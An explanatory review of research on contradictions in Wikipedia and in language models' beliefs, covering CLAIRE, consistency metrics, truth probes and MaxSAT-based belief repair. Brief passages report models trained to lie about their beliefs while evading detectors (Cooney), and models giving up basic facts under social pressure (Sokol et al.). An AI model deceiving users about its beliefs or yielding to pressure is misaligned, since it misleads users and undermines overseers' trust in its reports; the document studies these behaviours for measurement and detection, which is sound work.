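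A single refuting passage is enough to show that a fact is inconsistent with the rest of the corpus, but showing that it is consistent would require searching all of it. Ordinary fact-checking programs avoid this search by assuming that the corpus contains no contradictions, so they can stop at the first passage that supports or refutes a claim.

CLAIRE is a language model that alternates between searching and judging, so it can use one result to choose the next search. It can also look up how two similarly named people or things differ and get explanations of technical terms. It scores each fact from 0 to 1 for how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, and shows the evidence to a person.

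The team drew 700 atomic facts at random from a copy of Wikipedia dated November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 23, or 3.3 percent of the sample, contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. Using the normal approximation, the 99 percent confidence interval is roughly 1.6 to 5.0 percent. Applied to the whole encyclopedia, that range gives between 37.6 and 121.9 million inconsistent facts.

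The researchers call 3.3 percent a lower bound because they checked only the facts that CLAIRE flagged, and CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656. But the sample could by chance have a higher share of inconsistent facts than the whole corpus, so "at least 1.6 percent" is the safer claim.

The figure is not an error rate, because one false date can contradict many true ones and make them all count as inconsistent, while errors that no other article contradicts aren't counted.

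About half of CLAIRE's flags were correct, compared with 8 percent in the example above, even though it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of consistent facts. The share was higher mainly because CLAIRE gives one verdict per fact rather than per pair, and inconsistent facts are much more common than contradictory pairs.

Contradictions in Wikipedia also affect tests that treat it as a source of correct answers. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims for programs to check against Wikipedia. Semnani's team estimated that other passages in Wikipedia contradict 7.3 percent of the claims it labels as supported. In AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers, the figure was 4.0 percent. A program that finds a contradicting passage may therefore lose points for an answer Wikipedia supports.

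### The Duke of Châtellerault

In one case from FEVEROUS, François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, according to Wikipedia. But the box of key facts in the article "Duke of Châtellerault" gives 1492 as the year the title was created.

As with Costa's age, the contradiction alone doesn't show which date is wrong. The dates might belong to different titles, since François was a viscount before he was a duke.

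Semnani's team concluded that the box is wrong, and other evidence supports them. The main text of the same article gives 1515, and Francis I, who made François a duke, became king only in January 1515. François was born in 1492, so someone may have put his birth year in the wrong field. An editor who wanted to be sure would still look for a historical record of the grant, because the two passages that give 1515 may share a source.

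Finding an error doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. The box still gave 1492 when Bayer reviewed the study in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, written for the Signpost, a newspaper by Wikipedia's editors.

### What CLAIRE finds and what it gets wrong

To test detection systems, Semnani and colleagues built WikiCollide, a dataset of 955 Wikipedia facts that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent. They started with 89,300 facts from important articles and used a simple program to pick out those most likely to be inconsistent. As a result, 331 of the 955 are inconsistent, a far higher share than in Wikipedia as a whole. These break down as follows:

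| Type of clash | Share |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by more than one unit | 31.7% |
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
| Logical conflict, such as a denial | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Identity of a person, organization or place | 6.0% |
| Category | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

Numerical clashes make up 54.7 percent of the total. Many of those that differ by one unit involve years. Bayer notes that the sample is not representative of Wikipedia but thinks it still indicates which types are most frequent. Numerical clashes may be overrepresented, though, because they are among the easiest for a program to detect.

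The researchers scored each system by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen inconsistent fact than to a randomly chosen consistent one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. CLAIRE scored 0.751 on the test set, compared with 0.730 for a simpler system that searched once and judged all the passages together, and 0.722 for one that judged each passage separately.

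AUROC doesn't depend on how common contradictions are, so users can't use it to predict what share of flags will be right. The score also applies only to a set of difficult facts. All three systems used GPT-4o, which is now two years old, and current models may do considerably better.

All the systems often confused people or things with the same name. For example, one Wikipedia article mentions a Jonathan Browning born in 1859, and another is about his father, a gunsmith of the same name born in 1805. CLAIRE also raised false alarms over rounding, translated titles and facts from different periods. Some of these cases are hard for people too. One article gives the five-cent New York subway fare of 1904 as $2 in 2023 money, and another gives it as $1.70. The annotators decided that rounding might explain the difference.

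The last step, human review, is slow. The annotators the team recruited spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact. If CLAIRE flagged facts throughout English Wikipedia at the same rate as in the random sample, it would produce about 150 million flags, which would take around 16 million hours to review.

The system can still help people who are already checking an article. The team asked eight experienced Wikipedia editors to spend 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in each of two articles. The editors used a browser extension based on CLAIRE for one article and any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots, for the other. They found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies per hour with the extension, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. But the study was small, and the researchers had picked articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. The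 benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary article, where more of the flags would be false.

### Single documents, search results and other languages

If a document fits into one prompt, you can skip the search and ask a model to list every contradiction. When As Sami and colleagues did this with Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, the models found more than 90 percent of the contradictions planted within single policies, but less than 14 percent of what they reported was correct.

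A user also needs to know which sentences cause a contradiction. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model name the offending sentences, deleted them, and asked again until it found no more. Finally, they asked the model to remove its weaker suggestions. This method located the planted sentences better than other ways of prompting, but it was no better at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction.

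A chatbot that searches the web has to deal with several documents at once. According to the 2025 survey *Conflicts in Texts*, about a quarter of unambiguous factual questions put to Google bring up conflicting evidence. Twenty search results make 190 pairs, which are slow and expensive to check one by one for every question. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) therefore gave models the whole set of documents and asked whether it contained a conflict.

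The best of their four models, Claude 3 Sonnet with instructions to reason step by step, was right 71 percent of the time. When it reported a conflict, it was right in 95 percent of cases, but it found only 57 percent of the conflicts. It did much better on contradictions between two documents (83 percent) than on those within one document (45 percent). The models date from 2024 and the contradictions were artificial. Some may not have been contradictions, since human experts recognized just 17 of 40 conflicts that were meant to emerge only from three documents together.

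In the CLASH results, by contrast, the judges confirmed 82 to 94 percent of the contradictions planted within a single document of the local government's policies, but only 55 to 59 percent of those planted between documents. The system's search had already picked out the two clauses, so the judge didn't have to find them in a long text. But it still had to determine whether both applied to the same situation, which is probably easier when they come from the same policy.

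Models are also unlikely to mention a conflict unless asked. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested them with texts containing two conflicting answers to a question. In texts of about 1,000 words, the models almost always gave one answer and left out the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts when the researchers removed that instruction.

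Comparing languages adds another difficulty, because volunteers write and update each of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions separately. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that matches tables from different editions before comparing their contents. The matching is essential because a difference in the translation of a name can otherwise look like a contradiction. The 3.3 percent estimate covers only contradictions within English Wikipedia, and there does not yet seem to be a comparable estimate for contradictions between editions.

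### Beyond Wikipedia

Nobody appears to have measured how common contradictions are in a real pretraining corpus (the text from which a language model first learns), outside the part that comes from Wikipedia. Researchers who study the effects of conflicting training text can avoid this question by creating the text themselves. For example, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained a model on constructed biographies that disagreed about one detail of a person's life.

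Wikipedia editors can tag an article as contradicting itself or another article, and *WikiContradict* (2024) collected about 1,200 articles with such tags. But the people who prepare Wikipedia for model training usually remove these tags and leave the disputed text in.

Researchers should be able to measure the corpus's contradiction rate without comparing every pair of claims. As with Wikipedia, they could draw a few hundred facts at random and search the rest of the corpus for contradictions to each one. They would need a searchable copy of the corpus and a way to handle fiction, opinion and undated pages. It is hard to guess whether the rate would be higher than Wikipedia's. Most web pages have no editors trying to make them agree with other pages, but many contain facts that appear nowhere else, so nothing in the corpus could contradict them.

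## Measuring contradictions among a model's beliefs

A language model trained on contradictory text may contradict itself too. Contradictions are harder to find in a model than in an encyclopedia, because a model doesn't contain a list of statements. It writes text in response to prompts, and some of that text is fiction or a report of someone else's view. To find contradictions among a model's beliefs, researchers first need a way to tell which statements it believes.

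### Three tests of belief

The simplest way to test whether a model believes a statement is to ask it whether the statement is true. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) do this in *Language Models with Rationality*, treating a "yes" as belief.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, extend this to credence, the strength of a belief on a scale from 0 to 1. They add up the probabilities the model gives to all replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", do the same for replies that dissent, and calculate

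credence = assent / (assent + dissent).

If a model gives 60 percent probability to assent, 20 percent to dissent and 20 percent to evasive replies, the formula excludes the evasive replies and gives a credence of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The formula uses only how likely the model is to give each reply, so it doesn't work for a model that lies.

A single "yes" may also depend on the wording of the question. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) therefore expect a system that believes eagles are birds to say so however the question is worded, and to draw consequences such as "eagles lay eggs". Some failures on this test are just gaps in knowledge. For example, a person can believe that whales are mammals without knowing that mammals have three bones in the middle ear.

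Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models cases such as a patient who might have kidney disease and asked 16 questions about each. Three were about how likely the disease was, and 13 were about decisions, such as whether to test the patient. The researchers inferred one number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time.

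They also found that a model's belief can depend partly on its reasoning in a particular conversation. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each case several times and gave several probability estimates after each round. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences in the reasoning.

Researchers can also look inside the model. As a model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations alone whether the statement is true. If the probe also works on new kinds of statements, the model may represent internally whether a statement is true. Researchers could then use the probe to detect lies that a test based on answers might miss.

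### Should a language model be consistent?

Hofweber's team argue that some language models aren't required to be consistent. A contradiction is a fault in a person's beliefs because beliefs are supposed to be true, and the world contains no contradictions. A model that has only learned to predict text is supposed to match the text, which does contain contradictions. If half the texts in a corpus date a battle to 1412 and half to 1413, a model that gives each year a probability of one half has matched them exactly. On this view, the model's internal states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world.

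Later training can change this, because developers usually reward a model for good answers, and truthfulness is often part of what they reward. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the model's internal states then acquire the function of being true, so they can count as beliefs and ought to be consistent. One objection is that human raters can reward only what they think is true. The researchers leave this open but point out that human perception raises a similar problem, since it may show us only how things appear.

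Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, are more open to the idea that models that only predict text can have beliefs. They reply to critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together without reference to meaning. They compare a model to an investor who cares only about profit but still forms beliefs about companies because those beliefs help her make money. Tracking the truth may similarly help a model predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the parrot argument.

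This answers the critics better than it answers Hofweber's team, who accept that a model might build an accurate picture of the world in order to predict text. They argue that a false picture would serve just as well if it predicted the text equally well. The disagreement is therefore partly about how demanding the definition of "belief" should be. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that some philosophers think having beliefs requires little, unlike having conscious experience.

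Evidence is mixed on whether models that predict text track the truth. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave partly trained models correctly labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims. They then tested the models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The models' answers repeatedly switched between following what was true and what merely sounded true, even while their scores on ordinary tests stayed steady.

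Measures of contradiction are useful whichever side of the dispute is right, because contradictory answers mislead users. The dispute matters more for explaining why a model contradicts itself. A model trained for truthfulness may be failing to meet a standard of consistency, or it may be faithfully reproducing its training text. Hofweber's team think that telling these explanations apart will probably require training models on text whose consistency researchers control.

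### Looking for truth inside the model

Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on the model LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other subjects correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of statements about scientific facts. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the probes' training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to 53 to 60 percent.

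The probes had probably found something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences. Training them on more negations might fix that error, but researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they know, and most of those are also widely believed. A probe that detected "true and widely believed" would still pass the same tests.

Requiring consistency wouldn't rule this out. For any statement x and any property P,

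Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

"True and widely believed" therefore obeys this law of probability, as truth does. The same problem affects contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on how statements relate to their negations instead of on labels.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that probes fail on negations because of weaker models, not because of the probes themselves. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. But the researchers counted any score better than chance as a success, and the result doesn't show that the probes can tell truth from common belief.

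Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal signal to count as a belief:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right about things the model should know |
| Coherence | It obeys logic and stays the same when the wording changes |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects |
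| Use | The model relies on it when deciding what to write |

Their earlier paper illustrates the need for the last requirement with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can make good forecasts by reversing his advice, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. A probe might likewise extract the truth from activations that have no effect on the model's answers. Researchers can check for this by altering the activations and seeing whether the answers change.

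Some evidence suggests that models represent contradictions internally. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B 85 statements, such as one that an object is entirely red and not red. The model correctly flagged 93 percent of the problematic statements but recognized only 41 percent of the coherent ones, an average of 67 percent. A probe of the model's internal activations averaged 79 percent. However, the study is small, and the probe may have detected some other difference between the two groups, because all the coherent statements were written as controls for the problematic ones. Lee also didn't test whether the model uses the information the probe detected.

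Beliefs are harder to measure when a model lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and used their written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Detectors that used activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had simply been told to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 82 percent, partly because the verification favored beliefs that show up in such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. For now, it is probably more practical to look for contradictions in a model's answers.

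### Rewordings and negations

Elazar and colleagues reported in 2021 that the language models of the time gave inconsistent answers to factual questions. A common way to measure this is to ask a question in several wordings and count the pairs of answers that agree. If a model is asked for Australia's capital in five wordings and answers "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" once, six of the ten pairs agree, a score of 60 percent.

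A stricter measure counts a whole set of answers as inconsistent if one answer disagrees with the rest. Faghih and colleagues' worst-case figure of 47 percent is based on this kind of measure, so it isn't comparable with a score based on pairs.

A model that answers "yes" to everything gets a perfect score for consistency across rewordings of a question. You can catch this by asking about both a statement and its negation. In one example from Kassner and colleagues, a model accepted both that spiders give live birth and that they don't.

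A model's credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1. If its credence is 0.8 that the Nile is longer than the Amazon and 0.6 that it isn't, the total is 0.4 too high. Totals above 1 on many questions suggest that the model tends to agree with statements, and totals below 1 suggest that it tends to deny them. But a model that is confidently wrong about both statements can still have credences that add up to 1.

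### Counting broken rules

Other contradictions involve a rule that links different statements, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". In *BeliefBank*, Kassner and colleagues use a measure from Li and colleagues (2019), the conditional violation rate:

violation rate = rules violated / rules whose condition the model accepts.

Consistency is 1 minus this rate. Suppose a model labels as true the claims that a dolphin is a mammal, is a fish, breathes air and has a backbone, and labels as false the claims that it has gills, is a bird or has feathers.

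| Rule | Does the model accept the condition? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If a dolphin is a mammal, it breathes air | Yes | Satisfied |
| If a dolphin is a mammal, it has a backbone | Yes | Satisfied |
| If a dolphin is a fish, it has gills | Yes | Violated |
| If a dolphin is a fish, it is not a mammal | Yes | Violated |
| If a dolphin is a bird, it has feathers | No | Not counted |

The model violates two of the four applicable rules, so its violation rate is 50 percent. Leaving out the rule about birds matters because a model can satisfy thousands of irrelevant rules just by denying that dolphins are birds, insects or trees.

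The model could reach a rate of zero by denying that a dolphin is a fish. It could also reach zero by still saying that a dolphin is a fish, denying that it is a mammal, and saying that it has gills. Both sets of answers get the same score, although the second contains three false claims.

A model that denies every statement doesn't violate any of these rules, because it never accepts a condition. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, which a carelessly written program might report as perfect consistency.

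*BeliefBank* includes some rules that go from a feature to the things that have it, such as "if a dolphin has a backbone, it is a mammal, bird, reptile, amphibian or fish". This rule catches a model that says a dolphin has a backbone but denies that it belongs to any of these categories. Catching a model that also denies the backbone takes a rule that goes from a denial to an affirmation, such as "if a dolphin is not an invertebrate, it has a backbone". A model violates this rule if it denies that a dolphin is an invertebrate and also denies that it has a backbone.

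The result also depends on the quality of the rules. If a model correctly classifies penguins as birds that can't fly, its answers violate the rule "if X is a bird, X can fly". Someone who uses rules with exceptions should give them less weight or expect some true answers to violate them.

### Asking the same question again

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that is guessing will often answer a repeated question differently. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for errors by generating several more answers to the same prompt and checking whether they support each sentence of the original answer.

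Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar developed, works on the same principle. A program collects several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, using NLI to check that each answer entails the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If all ten answers to a question agree, H is 0. If they split into groups of six, three and one, H is about 0.90. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

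Neither method can be expected to catch an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. They then tested four models on two sets of questions, scoring each detection method by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

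| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The poor scores for semantic entropy follow almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. Some scores are below 0.5 because models sometimes vary their correct answers, and semantic entropy then rates those answers as more likely to be wrong than the repeated errors.

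A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6 percent of the cases where Qwen 2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer every time. Errors that both models make would still be hard to catch.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of their remaining mistakes. The largest models they compared had only about 70 billion parameters, so this may not hold for today's leading models.

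### Testing a belief through its neighbors

A model can answer a question correctly every time and still change its answer when given misleading context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 995 questions that a Qwen 3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. In one case, the model named the correct vice-president of the International Mathematical Union until the context showed simulated participants agreeing on someone else.

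The researchers suggest asking about related facts as well, such as other details of the vice-president's career. If p is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m related questions, the score is

p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and answers four related ones correctly 100, 90, 90 and 10 percent of the time. Its score is about 0.53, well below the related questions' ordinary average of 0.73, because the 10 percent result pulls the product down.

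Xu and colleagues then compared answers with high and low scores, using only questions that the models had always answered correctly. When one piece of misleading context imitated social pressure, three models lost 16 to 19 percentage points of accuracy on the highest-scoring 35 percent of questions and 26 to 29 points on the lowest-scoring 35 percent. A fourth model, which reasons before answering, lost 11 and 23 points respectively.

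This score depends on accuracy as well as consistency, because calculating it requires the correct answers to all the questions. A model with consistent but false beliefs about someone's career would score badly. The experiment also tested how well correct answers hold up under pressure, not whether consistency among related answers can reveal that an answer is wrong.

The team also trained models to give stable answers across different contexts, which made newly learned facts about 30 percent less fragile than other training methods did.

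### How consistent are current models?

No one seems to have published scores for the newest leading models on rewordings, negations and broken rules together. The evidence suggests that strong models are fairly consistent on direct factual questions and less consistent on disputed ones or under pressure.

The best recent evidence on strong models comes from Smolin and Wilder, whose tests included two versions of GPT-5.6. They presented the same decision in three ways. For example, they told a model to act if the chance of an event was above 20 percent, said that missing the event would be four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win four points or lose one. All three imply a 20 percent threshold for someone who maximizes the expected result. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

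Results for rewordings are less uniform. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) summarizes work by Moore and colleagues, who found that models were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics but less so on controversial ones.

Sokol and colleagues tested whether eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 keep to basic facts during an argument. In some conversations they offered no evidence, but told the model that they were friends and that friends trust each other. Some models then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some of the newer models held out longer, but the researchers still found ways to make models give up or suspend basic commitments. They were looking for conversations that had this effect, so the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Changing an answer after a long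 argument is also not quite the same kind of contradiction as accepting two incompatible statements in separate, neutral conversations.

### Are more consistent answers more accurate?

More capable models tend to be more consistent. Smolin and Wilder found this when they measured how predictable a model's answers are, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models more often pass checks of whether their beliefs are consistent. But larger and newer models also have more knowledge and better training, which could improve both consistency and ability, so the pattern doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate.

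The same caution applies to individual answers. Suppose a model gives steady answers to 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 of those right, while it wavers on the other 40 and gets 16 right. Its steady answers are correct 90 percent of the time and its wavering ones 40 percent, so steadiness is useful for deciding which answers to check.

If a developer then makes the model always repeat its first answer to each of the 40 questions, every answer becomes steady, but the model still gets only 70 of the 100 right. Steadiness also no longer helps identify wrong answers, because the wrong guesses look the same as the answers the model knew.

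Experiments that change consistency give a better idea of its effect on accuracy. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner's team added a program that changed a model's answers to remove conflicts among them. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, and overall accuracy did not fall. Their earlier BeliefBank system improved both consistency and accuracy. But according to the BeliefBank paper, previous attempts to train models to be more consistent had improved accuracy little or not at all.

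## Making a model's beliefs consistent, and what happens to accuracy

A program that removes contradictions from a model's answers needs a way to select which answers to change. If it mostly changes correct ones, the answers become more consistent but less accurate. Since 2021, several research groups have made this selection with a solver that weighs the model's answers against logical rules. Others have trained models to follow the rules without a solver.

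### Choosing which belief to give up

These solvers work on weighted MaxSAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each statement so that the total weight of violated constraints is as small as possible. The constraints include both the rules and the model's own answers. Each answer's weight is the model's confidence in it, so changing a confident answer adds more to the total than changing an unsure one.

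In one case from the BeliefBank experiments, Kassner and colleagues found that a model accepted both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". Suppose its confidence was 0.9 in the first statement and 0.6 in the second, and a rule with a weight of 2 says that nothing can be both. The solver has four options:

| "A pine is a plant" | "A pine is a vertebrate" | What this violates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
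| True | True | The rule | 2.0 |
| True | False | The answer about vertebrates | 0.6 |
| False | True | The answer about plants | 0.9 |
| False | False | Both answers | 1.5 |

The option with the lowest penalty is to drop the claim about vertebrates, which makes both answers correct. But if the two confidence levels were swapped, the solver would drop the claim about plants, and the model would answer that a pine is a vertebrate and not a plant. Those answers are consistent, but both are wrong, so accuracy would fall from one in two to zero.

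The weight of the rule also matters. If it were only 0.5, leaving the contradiction in place would carry the smallest penalty. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give the rules relative to the model's confidence.

Other beliefs can change the outcome. Suppose the confidence levels are swapped, but the model also believes, with confidence 0.5, that a pine is a tree, and another strong rule says that trees are plants. Dropping "a pine is a plant" now means dropping "a pine is a tree" as well, for a total penalty of 1.1. Dropping "a pine is a vertebrate" has a penalty of only 0.9, so the solver correctly drops that belief instead. The main argument for the method is that true beliefs usually fit with many others, unlike stray errors.

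False beliefs can support each other in the same way. If the model also believes, with confidence 0.5, that a pine has a backbone, and a strong rule says that anything with a backbone is a vertebrate, the penalty for giving up the two false beliefs rises to 1.4. The solver then gives up the two true beliefs instead, because the penalty for that is only 1.1.

### Counting fixed and broken answers

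When every answer is either true or false, changing an answer either fixes an error or breaks a correct answer. The effect on the number of correct answers is therefore

net gain = errors fixed − correct answers broken.

Accuracy rises only if more than half of the changed answers were wrong. How much consistency improves makes no difference to this sum.

Suppose two of a model's beliefs conflict and a solver drops one of them. If exactly one is false and the model's confidence doesn't indicate which, the solver will drop the false one half the time, so the expected gain in accuracy is zero. If both are false, dropping either one improves accuracy. Repair is therefore more likely to help a model that accepts too many false statements.

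### A large gain with hand-made rules

BeliefBank was an early test of this kind of repair on a language model. In ten batches, the researchers asked Macaw, a question-answering model, whether 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants were true. After each batch, a solver revised all the answers so far, using rules such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish".

Most of the statements were false, so a model that denied everything would have been right most of the time. The researchers therefore measured accuracy with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of the model's "true" answers that are correct, and R is recall, the share of true statements that the model accepts.

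They also reminded the model of its earlier answers about the same animal or plant. For example, the model wrongly said that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when reminded that swallows are not fish.

| Method | F1 (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Reminders chosen at random | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Reminders chosen for relevance | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

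The solver greatly improved both F1 and consistency. But random reminders raised F1 by 8.5 points without making the answers more consistent, so a model's accuracy can improve for reasons other than consistency.

The solver also made mistakes. The model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it believed that rats catch mice and have tails. Several rules treated such features as weak evidence that an animal is a cat. Together these rules outweighed a strong rule against that conclusion, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat".

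### Why BeliefBank gained so much

Part of the gain came from knowledge in the rules. The researchers took the rules from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and WordNet, a dictionary database, and checked many of them by hand. A rule that no plant is a vertebrate may add a fact the model lacks, so repairing the model's beliefs with such rules is partly a fact check against an outside source.

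The raw model also made mostly one kind of error. It accepted about 98 percent of the true statements, but only about 54 percent of the statements it accepted were true. It even agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Suppose a model with these rates judges 1,000 statements, of which 100 are true:

| | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "true" | 98 | 83 |
| Model says "false" | 2 | 817 |

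Even a randomly chosen change from "true" to "false" would be right 46 percent of the time for this model, while a change from "false" to "true" would almost always be wrong. A rule that two things exclude each other can only change answers from "true" to "false", so it suits this model well. The mistake about rats and cats was a change from "false" to "true".

The test labels may also have inflated the method's score. People labeled only the statements that didn't follow from others, and the researchers derived the remaining labels with the same rules the solver used. If a rule has exceptions, the repaired answers and the answer key can therefore contain the same error. For example, a rule that all birds fly would make "penguins fly" count as correct. The researchers also chose the rule weights that gave the highest F1 on 1,072 labeled statements about seven other animals and plants.

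The gain is probably still real, since most of the rules are true, but it shows the value of consistency with good rules rather than consistency among the model's own beliefs. A small extra experiment supports this reading. When a person corrected the roughly six false beliefs left after the first batch, the final F1 and consistency scores each rose by another 2 points, beyond the effect of the corrected beliefs themselves, because the solver spread this outside information to related answers.

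### Rules from a classifier

Writing rules by hand is impractical for most subjects. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) introduced ConCoRD, a system that instead uses relations an NLI classifier finds between pairs of answers. In their example, a model's top answer for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is "Tbilisi". The classifier detects a contradiction, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the model's second choice, Kabul.

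They tested two sizes of Macaw on the BeliefBank statements and measured consistency against the hand-made rules:

| Model | Rules used for repair | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Macaw | None | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Smaller Macaw | Hand-made | 0.862 | 0.934 |
| Smaller Macaw | From the classifier | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Larger Macaw | None | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Larger Macaw | Hand-made | 0.905 | 0.936 |
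| Larger Macaw | From the classifier | 0.931 | 0.947 |

For the smaller model, the hand-made rules produced more consistent answers, but the classifier's rules produced more accurate ones. Choosing between the two repairs by consistency would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the classifier did better because the system discards relations the classifier is unsure about, while the hand-made rules apply whether or not they fit the case.

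This result also suggests that the shared origin of rules and labels doesn't explain all of BeliefBank's gain, since the classifier's rules scored higher on the same labels. But the classifier had been trained on sentence pairs labeled by people, so it too added outside knowledge. The gains in the two papers aren't comparable in size, because the same smaller version of Macaw had an F1 before repair of 0.831 here and 0.693 in BeliefBank.

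Mitchell and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers ConCoRD corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. On the BeliefBank statements, it corrected 723 of the larger model's answers and made 277 wrong, a net gain of 446. In a test with 6,751 questions about images, it corrected 576 answers from a model called LXMERT and made 238 wrong. The net gain of 338 matches the rise in accuracy from 65.6 to 70.6 percent. In both tests, more than a quarter of these changes made a correct answer wrong.

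### Rules from the model itself

*Language Models with Rationality* tests more directly whether a model's own beliefs can correct one another. Its system, REFLEX, takes both the beliefs and the rules from the model. Kassner and colleagues had an 11-billion-parameter model write reasons for each answer to a multiple-choice question, then reasons for those reasons. The system added the negation of each statement, then queried the model on how strongly it believed each statement and whether the reasons implied the conclusions. This produced a network averaging more than 350 nodes per question, and a MaxSAT solver made the network as consistent as possible.

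| Set of questions | Number of questions | Consistency before and after (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

Consistency rose, but accuracy barely changed. There were about two more correct answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz.

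The answers the solver fixes and the ones it breaks can cancel out, as two examples show. In the first, the model answered that heating ice does not leave a puddle, although it believed that heating ice melts it and that melted ice leaves a puddle. The solver corrected the answer. In the second, the model correctly answered that river deltas cannot always provide fresh water. But it firmly believed that a river delta is a water reservoir and that a water reservoir can always provide fresh water, so the solver made the answer wrong. The reasoning has the same form in both cases, and the solver cannot detect that only the beliefs about ice are true.

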